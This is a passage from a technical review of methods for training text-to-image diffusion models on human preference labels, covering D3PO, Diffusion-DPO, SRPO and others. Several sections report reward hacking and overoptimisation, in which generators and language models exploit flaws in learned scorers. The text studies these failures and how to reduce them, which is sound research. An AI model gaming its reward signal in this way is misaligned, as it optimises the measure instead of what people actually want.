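For the first two tasks, people marked images as deformed or unsafe, and the program paired them with unmarked images from the same prompt. Each prompt had seven images, so a group with three deformed hands and four normal ones gives 12 pairs. After training, the share of normal hands rose markedly and the generator consistently made safe images. Both tasks were narrow, because every hand came from the prompt "1 hand" and the safety experiment used 14 short prompts.

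For the third task, people compared four versions of the generator on 300 prompts. They chose D3PO's image 55.7% of the time, against 14.7% for the untrained generator, 11% for supervised fine-tuning and 18.7% for reward weighting. Reward weighting is a weak baseline because it made the generator worse in Xu and colleagues' tests. The comparison didn't include ReFL or a policy gradient method.

These experiments show that a few thousand labels can be enough to fix a narrow fault without a reward model. Yang and colleagues didn't fit a reward model to the same labels, so the experiments don't show that one would have failed. It might have worked reasonably well for the third task, since Xu and colleagues' reward model lost little accuracy when they trained it on a similar number of comparisons.

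D3PO also had the advantage of new labels in every round, which kept the comparisons relevant to the images the generator was currently making. A team could also use new labels to refit a reward model every round. An experiment to measure what the reward model contributes would have to give both methods the same new labels.

### Two methods trained on the same scorer

Many experiments with "reward-free" methods use a reward model to label the pairs. Yang and colleagues did this when they compared D3PO with policy gradient methods. They trained D3PO only on which image in each pair scored higher, and the other methods on the scores themselves. Over 400 epochs of 80 images, with five random seeds, D3PO's results were close to those of the best competing methods.

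In *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, Wu and colleagues compare D3PO with the policy gradient method DDPO on six scorers. Each figure below comes from a generator trained and tested with the scorer in that row. VP-Score is another model that predicts preferences. Compressibility is the negative of the image's file size, so higher is better in every row.

| Scorer | Animals: untrained | Animals: DDPO | Animals: D3PO | Pick-a-Pic: untrained | Pick-a-Pic: DDPO | Pick-a-Pic: D3PO |
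|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 5.79 | 6.57 | 6.46 | 5.28 | 5.41 | 5.47 |
| ImageReward | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| HPS v2 | 27.51 | 28.00 | 27.80 | 23.36 | 24.07 | 24.11 |
| PickScore | 20.20 | 20.24 | 20.40 | 19.60 | 19.79 | 19.67 |
| VP-Score | 25.61 | 25.77 | 26.09 | 22.96 | 23.43 | 23.30 |
| Compressibility | −105.51 | −37.37 | −29.31 | −143.82 | −93.44 | −97.57 |

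Neither DDPO nor D3PO is consistently better. Each leads on three scorers for the animal prompts. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, DDPO leads on three, D3PO leads on two, and they tie on ImageReward. The figures are averages of three runs without a measure of spread, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

An earlier paper, *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports exactly the same animal results for both methods on every scorer except VP-Score, which it didn't use, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. Ren and colleagues trained both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same 20 denoising steps, 10,000 training samples and batch size of 2. Both methods also used the settings from the D3PO paper, apart from the smaller batch. The smaller batch may have put DDPO at a disadvantage,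 since policy gradients are noisy in small batches.

A little algebra makes the close results less surprising. For one comparison at one step, D3PO changes the generator in the direction

$$f\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)\Big]$$

where $f$ is $\beta$ times the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. While the trained generator and the reference are still identical, that probability is one half, so $f=\beta/2$ for every pair. The update is then a policy gradient in which the preferred image has a reward of $+1$ and the rejected image $-1$. GRPO assigns those same relative scores in a group of two, however far apart the original scores are.

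D3PO on newly generated images is therefore very close to reinforcement learning that doesn't use the size of the reward gap. It still needs rollouts, and when a scorer labels the pairs, the scorer's mistakes carry over into training. Wu and colleagues' comparison tests two ways of using a reward model, so it provides little evidence about training without one.

AI labels can also replace human labels in Diffusion-DPO. Lamba and colleagues describe a version trained on AI feedback that performed about as well as the one trained on human preferences. Using AI feedback relieves a shortage of human labels but makes the generator depend on an AI judge.

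### Instability and overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so the loss can fall even when both rewards decrease. Suppose a generator's error in predicting noise is 0.100 on both images of a pair. If training raises the error to 0.101 on the preferred image and 0.103 on the rejected one, Diffusion-DPO's loss falls even though the generator has become worse at denoising both images.

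Kang and colleagues observed a related failure. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO kept the trained generator close to the original, which made training stable but limited the improvement. They therefore replaced the reference generator with the current one every 32 updates. The gap between the implicit rewards grew, but so did the prediction errors, until the generator diverged and image quality fell.

They fixed this by freezing the reference model once it had moved a set distance from the original. Their full method, which also gave more weight to the noisiest denoising steps, beat Diffusion-DPO in 67% to 70% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over five automatic scorers. The preference dataset stayed the same, so the divergence came from the rule for updating the reference.

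Wu and colleagues found that during D3PO training on the aesthetic scorer, ImageReward and compressibility, the probability of rejected images kept rising relative to the original generator. The loss allows this as long as the probability of preferred images rises more. The researchers warn that a generator trained this way could produce more of the faults that people reject.

Ren and colleagues attribute part of the problem to D3PO pairing images from separate denoising paths. If the two noisy inputs affect the generator's parameters in similar ways, part of the update points towards the rejected sample. But an ordinary policy gradient for the same two images contains the same term, so this alone can't make D3PO less stable than DDPO.

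Their remedy is to start both samples from the same noisy image at every step and rank them there. This raised the aesthetic score on animal prompts from D3PO's 6.46 to 6.66 and the ImageReward score from 0.95 to 1.20. But people can't reliably rank half-denoised images, so the method estimates each finished image and scores it with a reward model, which the reward-free method it fixes did not need.

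Wu and colleagues add a penalty for raising the probability of rejected samples. D3PO's aesthetic score rose from 6.46 to 7.33 with this penalty, but that score was also the training target, so the rise could include overoptimisation. The model collapsed when they made the penalty for their own method 100 times stronger than its default.

When Wu and colleagues trained for longer, increasing the number of training samples from 10,000 to 30,000, the aesthetic rewards of D3PO and SPO also collapsed. SPO is a DPO-style method that trains its own reward model to judge noisy images. The researchers didn't run DDPO for as long, so the test can't show which approach is more stable.

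It is also unclear how well D3PO's improvements carry over to new prompts, because two papers report conflicting results. Wu and colleagues trained it on animals and tested it on Pick-a-Pic prompts, where the aesthetic score fell from 5.28 to 5.20. In Ren and colleagues' version of this test, the score rose from 5.69 to 6.14, compared with 5.94 for DDPO. The untrained generator's scores differ between the papers, so the two tests probably used different prompts or ways of measuring.

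In *SEE-DPO*, Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024) report overfitting and reward hacking in D3PO, Diffusion-DPO and SPO during prolonged training. They repeatedly generated new images, ranked them with an existing reward model and trained on the rankings. The images became distorted, and the KL penalty reduced the problem without solving it. They blame the low variety of the original generator's images, which training lowers further, and add a term that rewards variety. Since a reward model ranked the images, its errors could also have contributed.

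Language models provide cleaner evidence of overoptimisation without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used a fixed set of comparisons, three DPO-style losses and seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

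Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points. With a weak constraint, many runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves well. The smallest model overoptimised soonest. The accuracy of the implicit reward predicted summary quality poorly.

Rafailov and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of three possible answers. The dataset contains two comparisons, in which one person prefers the first answer to the second and another prefers the reverse. If the original model gives all three answers equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely. A model that splits its output evenly between those two therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged.

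A separate reward model would have no more information about the third answer. But RLHF samples from the model's full distribution and applies the KL penalty to every sample, so a large shift towards the third answer would need a high reward to offset the penalty. DPO's loss includes only the compared answers. In this tiny example, DPO training that starts from the original model would leave it unchanged, because the two comparisons cancel out exactly. In a neural network, the answers share parameters, so learning from some comparisons can also make unseen answers more likely. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a small simulation, where three DPO-style losses all shifted probability towards sequences outside the data.

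### When a separate reward model needs fewer comparisons

In theory, a shortage of comparisons could hurt DPO more than RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) studies a language model that writes two-token answers. A reward model only has to learn how good the finished answer is. DPO trains the model that chooses the first token, so that model's probabilities must also reflect the expected reward when the original model continues from that token. This expected reward can depend on many features even if the reward itself depends on few.

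In Shi and colleagues' example, the first token has $d$ features. Only $k$ of them directly affect the true reward, but the value of the continuation can depend on all $d$. They measure error as the average squared mistake in the predicted reward gap within each compared pair. After $n$ comparisons, the best reward model's error is at most about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$.

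With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=20$, $k\log d$ is about 138. Ignoring constants, DPO's error is about seven times as large as the reward model's, and DPO needs about seven times as many comparisons to match it. However, the best reward model depends on finding the right 20 features, and a brute-force search would have to consider about $3\times10^{41}$ sets. A practical method that penalises the total size of the weights has a weaker guarantee of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$.

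| Comparisons | Reward model, exact search | Reward model, practical method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.069 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00014 | 0.012 | 0.0010 |
| 7,000,000 | 0.000020 | 0.0044 | 0.00014 |

These rates leave out constants and the terms for the confidence level, so they don't predict actual errors. The lower limit on DPO's error also holds only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2\log d$, or about 7 million comparisons here. At that size, the practical method's guarantee is about 31 times worse than DPO's. Below about 7,200 comparisons, its guarantee is better than DPO's, but the theorem doesn't rule out DPO doing better than its own guarantee there. The advantage is therefore proved only for the exact search with a very large dataset, which a team short of labels wouldn't have.

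The example also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the features are known and bounded, and that the compared pairs vary enough along all of them. The second token repeats the first in every compared answer, and its reward weights are known in advance. Shi and colleagues designed the features so that the value of the continuation would depend on many of them. Their theorem doesn't directly extend to three tokens, let alone to 20 denoising steps, but the intuition does, because a diffusion model's early steps also have to reflect the expected quality of the finished image.

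The method used to fit the reward model must also exploit the fact that few features matter. A plain Bradley–Terry fit to the same features has only the $d/n$ guarantee, the same as DPO. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough, compared with 2% in the worked example. With 1,000 features, those shares would reduce the advantage from sevenfold to between 1.9-fold and 3.4-fold.

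Shi and colleagues also tested the prediction on a 774-million-parameter language model, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and two kinds of preference. They trained one copy of the model with DPO and another as a separate reward model, and the reward model's advantage appeared as the number of comparisons fell. This experiment is more relevant to a small team than the theorem is, but it measured how well each method learned the reward, not the quality of the text after RLHF.

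A similar test for images would need no rollouts. Kang and colleagues have already tested a generator trained with their reference updates this way, measuring how often its implicit reward was higher for the preferred image in 5,000 held-out pairs. A team could repeat this with generators and reward models trained on the same subsets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons.

Shi and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, DPO outperforms RLHF if the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences but the generator can represent the ideal policy. RLHF loses information when it fits the reward, and further training on that reward can't recover it. They confirmed this in an experiment that froze most of the reward model's layers. If both models have the same limitations, ordinary DPO and RLHF do equally well, but DPO with newly generated pairs can do better than either.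 If both models are limited in different ways, either method can do better.

RLHF outperforms DPO if the reward model can represent people's preferences but the generator can't represent the ideal policy. RLHF can still use the reward to identify the best policy the generator can represent, while DPO may produce a worse one, even with newly generated pairs.

Both kinds of limitation occur in image generation. Reward models built on CLIP did no better than chance at judging where objects were, which favours DPO if the generator can learn those relations from the comparisons. But Yang, Wu, Ren and their colleagues all trained only small added components of the generator to save memory, and this kind of restriction favours RLHF.

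## Studies that relieve the shortage of labels

Testing remedies also gives evidence about what is limiting a generator. If it improves when given the information that the missing comparisons would have provided, the shortage was probably holding it back. If the same labels work well with a different training method, the problem lay elsewhere. This reasoning requires counting the labels correctly, because some methods that seem to need very few rely on reward models that other teams trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

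### Training on fewer comparisons

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained generators with DPO on 5,000 of the roughly 850,000 comparisons in Pick-a-Pic v2. Their selection program, FiFA, gives each comparison a value that combines the gap between PickScore's scores for the two images, a language model's rating of the prompt, and the prompt's distance from similar prompts. It then keeps the comparisons with the highest values.

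Training SDXL on this selection took 18.3 GPU-hours, including the time to make the selection. Yang, Kim and colleagues estimate from the first 20 steps that training on the full dataset takes about 1,760 GPU-hours. People who compared the two versions on 400 prompts preferred the one trained on the selection 54.8% of the time and the one trained on the full dataset 37.0% of the time.

Much of FiFA's saving comes from training for 100 steps instead of 1,000, which a team could also do with the full dataset. But in tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FiFA's selection of pairs gave better results than a random subset, and pairs with small score gaps gave the worst results. Performance fell when the selection grew beyond 5,000 pairs, probably because the added pairs were less informative.

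A few thousand comparisons can therefore be enough for DPO if they are well chosen. But FiFA chose them with PickScore, which had been trained on more than half a million comparisons, so the method saves computing without saving much labelling. A team with only 5,000 comparisons is in a situation closer to training on the random subset.

The generator also learns the preferences of the model that selects its training comparisons. Yang, Kim and colleagues used HPS v2 to select comparisons from that model's own training set and trained SDXL on them. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, SDXL's HPS v2 score rose from 26.85 to 27.26, but its PickScore fell slightly, from 22.28 to 22.24. Training on the whole set raised both scores slightly.

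Training on the selected pairs was also steadier. The loss fell quickly, whereas on the full dataset it converged slowly and sometimes rose. Dataset size may not explain the difference, because pairs with an obvious winner are easier to fit and the runs used different learning rates and batch sizes. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that training is unstable because comparisons are scarce.

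In *SAIL*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) chose and labelled their training data without a reward model. They first trained a generator with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human comparisons drawn at random from Pick-a-Pic v2. The generator then made eight images for each of several thousand new prompts, and they ranked these images by its implicit reward, averaged over ten random draws of noise. They paired the best image with the worst for each prompt and trained the generator on a mixture of these pairs and the human comparisons. They then repeated the process.

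The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Training | Human comparisons | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.62 | −0.01 | 26.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.07 | 26.38 |
| Diffusion-DPO, then three rounds of self-labelling | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.23 | 26.75 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 851,293 | 21.07 | 0.21 | 26.57 |
| Diffusion-DPO, then two rounds of self-labelling | 851,293 | 21.27 | 0.43 | 26.81 |

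When trained on 6% of the comparisons, Diffusion-DPO alone achieved 40% of the improvement in PickScore that it achieved with the full dataset, and 59% on SDXL. Adding self-labelling closed most of the remaining gap in PickScore and gave better results than the full dataset on the other two measures. He et al. used only automatic scorers, so it isn't clear that people would see the same improvement.

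The self-made labels contain no new human judgements. They may help because they cover images from the current generator, or because training goes on for longer. Two rounds of self-labelling raised the ImageReward score by 0.22 after training on the full dataset of human comparisons, but by only 0.10 after training on 50,000 of them. If self-labelling worked mainly by making up for missing labels, it should have helped less with the full dataset. This comparison is rough because the two experiments took their new prompts from different sources.

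The human comparisons remained useful in the second round. When He and colleagues left them out, PickScore fell from 20.89 to 20.86 instead of rising to 20.95, and images made from different starting noise began to look alike. The other two scores still rose, but by less.

This remedy replaces annotators' time with computing. Three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 covered 50,000 prompts, and the generator made 400,000 images with 50 steps each, which takes 20 million passes. Ranking the images took another 8 million. Training once on all 851,293 comparisons takes the equivalent of only 5 to 7 million passes. A team that makes up for a shortage of comparisons this way can therefore need considerably more computing.

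### Borrowing other people's labels

*CRAFT* (2026) built a training set without collecting new human labels. It took 10,000 prompts from the Human Preference Dataset, used a language model to rewrite each one several times, and made images for every version with the generator to be trained. It then filtered the images with HPS v2.1, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor.

This method relies on over a million human labels, counting those used to train PickScore and HPS v2, the predecessor of HPS v2.1. A team that wants generally attractive pictures can reuse these labels at almost no cost, but they probably won't help a team that wants accurate medical illustrations, because the models trained on them learned little about what makes one such illustration better than another.

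Personalising a generator can require even fewer new labels. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, adapted the generator Stable Cascade to a new user from four comparisons. A vision–language model processes the four prompts with their preferred and rejected images, and its internal state becomes a list of numbers that represents the user. Layers added to the generator take this list as an extra input, and the generator needs no further training for a new user.

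Dang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which images suited each user. It preferred the personalised generator's images to the untrained generator's 78% of the time for users whose comparisons were not in the training data, and 83% of the time for users whose comparisons were. The untrained generator is a weak baseline because ordinary DPO would also have improved it, so some of the 78% reflects tastes that most users share.

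The added layers learned from about 800,000 comparisons by 5,000 people. Four comparisons from a new user are only enough to place that user among tastes the generator already covers, and even that may depend on more than which images the user chose. A classifier could narrow 300 users down to 16 candidates that included the right one 90% of the time, but Pick-a-Pic users wrote their own prompts, so their favourite subjects probably helped to identify them.

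### Starting from a better backbone

A larger backbone adds no human comparisons but may need fewer of them. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, built reward models on vision–language models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each model receives two images, the prompt and written criteria, and the reward is the probability it gives to the word "yes" when asked whether one image is better than the other:

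$$r=P(\text{"yes"}\mid x_1,x_2,c,\text{instructions})$$

Wu, Gao and colleagues trained generators on these rewards with ReFL. Larger reward models led to better images, and their scores stayed more varied late in training, which the researchers interpret as less reward hacking. At two billion parameters, scores also stayed more varied when the reward was the probability of "yes" than when it was an ordinary numerical score. Varied scores are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because a reward model's random errors also add variance.

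These results fit Ma and colleagues' finding that HPSv3's large dataset improved a CLIP backbone only slightly. But some of the improvement in *RewardDance* may come from a stronger AI model, which wrote explanations that the reward models also learned from.

The larger backbone needs more memory and computation. Its 26 billion parameters take up 52 GB at two bytes each. If computation grows in proportion to size, one pass takes about ten times as much as a pass through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters. In the GRPO budget worked out earlier, scoring would rise from about 2% of the computation to between 17% and 20%. ReFL needs further memory because it also has to send gradients back through the judge.

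*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids a separate large judge by building the reward model from the image generator's own network. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, then decodes it into pixels. An ordinary reward model needs the decoded picture, but one built from the generator can score the noisy latent directly. At each step, the training program samples four candidates for the next latent, scores them, and applies a DPO-style loss to the best and worst.

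The table gives the computing in A100 GPU-hours. SPO's reward model needs decoded pictures.

| Generator | Method | Fitting the reward model | Training the generator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SPO | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent reward model | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 0 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
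| SDXL | SPO | 116 | 118 | 234 |
| SDXL | Latent reward model | 52 | 40 | 92 |

On SDXL, the method without a reward model took 28 times as much computing as the method with the latent reward model, and it scored lower on every general preference measure. Training with a separate reward model therefore doesn't have to take a lot of computing. Fitting the reward model took more than half of the total computing here, but only because the rest of the training took so little.

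The latent reward model also worked better with fewer labels. The researchers kept 168,539 of Pick-a-Pic's 511,840 comparisons, dropping those in which the preferred image matched the prompt less well or scored much lower for aesthetics. A person may prefer an image for its fine detail even though it matches the prompt less well, but heavy noise hides that detail, so the label may be wrong for the noisy version. The filter raised the trained generator's PickScore from 21.49 to 21.69 and its GenEval score from 45.7 to 48.4. A stricter filter, which left 101,573 comparisons, still gave a higher PickScore than no filter.

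One disadvantage is that the reward model works only with the latent format it was trained on. The version built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the same format, but lowered SDXL's GenEval score from 49.4 to 40.9. A team that changes format has to fit a new reward model, although it can reuse the comparisons.

Khan and colleagues also built their reward model on a generator, using the 5,007 images with correct and altered prompts described earlier. Fitting the reward model took about 8 H100 GPU-hours, and training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with it took about 90. Stable Diffusion's score on GenEval2, a harder test than GenEval, rose from 18.1 to 21.4, and its average HPSv3 score rose from 6.7 to 8.1. The method needs no preference comparisons, but people had to check the images. They discarded 25% to 30% of them, so they must have looked at about 7,000.

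One test by Khan and colleagues comes close to showing that a bad reward model can make training collapse. When they froze the whole backbone and trained only a small scoring network on top, the reward model ranked the correct prompt first for only 29% of images, and training on it lowered the generator's GenEval2 score to 3.3. When they added small trainable components throughout the backbone, the reward model reached 95% and the generator improved. Both versions learned from the same 5,007 images, so a lack of data didn't cause the collapse. But a reward model that ranks as badly because it had too few comparisons could plausibly cause the same collapse.

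### Caution about uncertain scores

Another remedy is to train more cautiously where the reward is uncertain, without adding labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues tested this on language models, using a gold reward model as the judge. They fitted several reward models to the same comparisons from different random starting points, then optimised against either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods greatly reduced overoptimisation. They are practical versions of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues studied in theory.

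Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of language reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members often made the same mistakes.

A simple calculation shows why shared mistakes matter. Suppose each reward model's error has a part common to all members, with variance $s$, and an independent part with variance $i$. Averaging $k$ models leaves an error variance of

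$$s+\frac{i}{k}$$

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and the shared error $s$ and each model's independent error $i$ both have a variance of 0.5. When a single model gives an image a high score, on average 50% of the score's excess over the mean reflects true quality. Averaging the scores of five models raises that share to 63%, but no number of models can raise it above 67%. Models trained on the same few comparisons are all affected by whatever was unusual about that sample, so much of the error from scarce data may be shared error, which averaging doesn't reduce.

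Five small reward models would add about 8% to 10% to the computing in the earlier GRPO budget, while five copies of a 26-billion-parameter judge would add far more.

Evidence from images is thinner. Uehara and colleagues' penalty for uncertainty helped with Stable Diffusion, but they didn't test it on scarce comparisons. Other image researchers combine reward models that measure different things, rather than averaging several estimates of one thing. In one of Khan and colleagues' comparisons, adding an aesthetic predictor to the GenEval reward raised the aesthetic score from 5.2 to 6.9 but cut the GenEval2 score from 22.7 to 12.5, well below the untrained generator's score. Shen and colleagues paired HPS v2.1, which favours oversaturated images, with CLIPScore, which favours underexposed ones. The result was a compromise between the two biases rather than an unbiased reward.

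### The same labels, used differently

Whether training helps can depend on which denoising steps are trained. The latent reward model experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared different choices of steps using the same reward model and labels. Training only the last, least noisy steps lowered PickScore from 20.56 to 20.46. Training only the first, noisiest steps raised it to 21.54, almost as high as training every step.

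Shen and colleagues kept the reward model, HPS v2.1, fixed and changed the rest of the training. They trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, including DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. People then rated images for 500 prompts, with five ratings per prompt.

| Method | HPS v2.1 score | Rated excellent for realism | Rated excellent overall | H20 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% | — |
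| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

"Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference" introduces two methods, Direct-Align and SRPO. Direct-Align adds known noise to an image, uses the generator to predict a small part of that noise, and removes the rest using a stored copy. The result is clear enough to score even when the image was very noisy, so training can include the early denoising steps that ReFL and DRaFT leave out.

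By itself, this new optimiser did not solve the problem. Direct-Align raised the HPS v2.1 score, but people rated fewer of its images excellent than the untrained generator's. The large improvement came with SRPO, which also changes how the program uses the reward model. It scores each image twice, once with a phrase such as "realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted phrase such as "CG render", and rewards the difference. If the score is the sum of a part $s$ that depends on the prompt and a bias $b$ that depends only on the image, the bias cancels:

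$$\big[s(x,c_1)+b(x)\big]-\big[s(x,c_2)+b(x)\big]=s(x,c_1)-s(x,c_2)$$

Suppose a portrait scores 0.30 with the first phrase and 0.26 with the second, and that making it redder adds 0.02 to both. The difference stays at 0.04, so training does not push the generator toward redder images. A bias that raises one score more than the other would still affect the difference.

SRPO increased the share of excellent images more than fivefold without any new comparisons. HPS v2.1 therefore already contained enough information for a much better result, and a shortage of labels can't explain why the other methods did so badly with it. The HPS v2.1 score was the same after training as before, so a team that tracked only this score would have seen no improvement.

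SRPO did need some new human guidance, because the researchers chose the two phrases. These made realism the goal of training, and realism was also one of the qualities that people rated. SRPO also benefited from existing human comparisons. When Shen and colleagues replaced HPS v2.1 with plain CLIP, which was not trained on preference comparisons, the images improved less.

The method also works less well where the reward model has little training data. Phrases common in that data, such as "painting", changed the images most reliably. "Cyberpunk" was rarer, and training with it produced grid-like faults, so people rated most of those images about the same as the untrained generator's.
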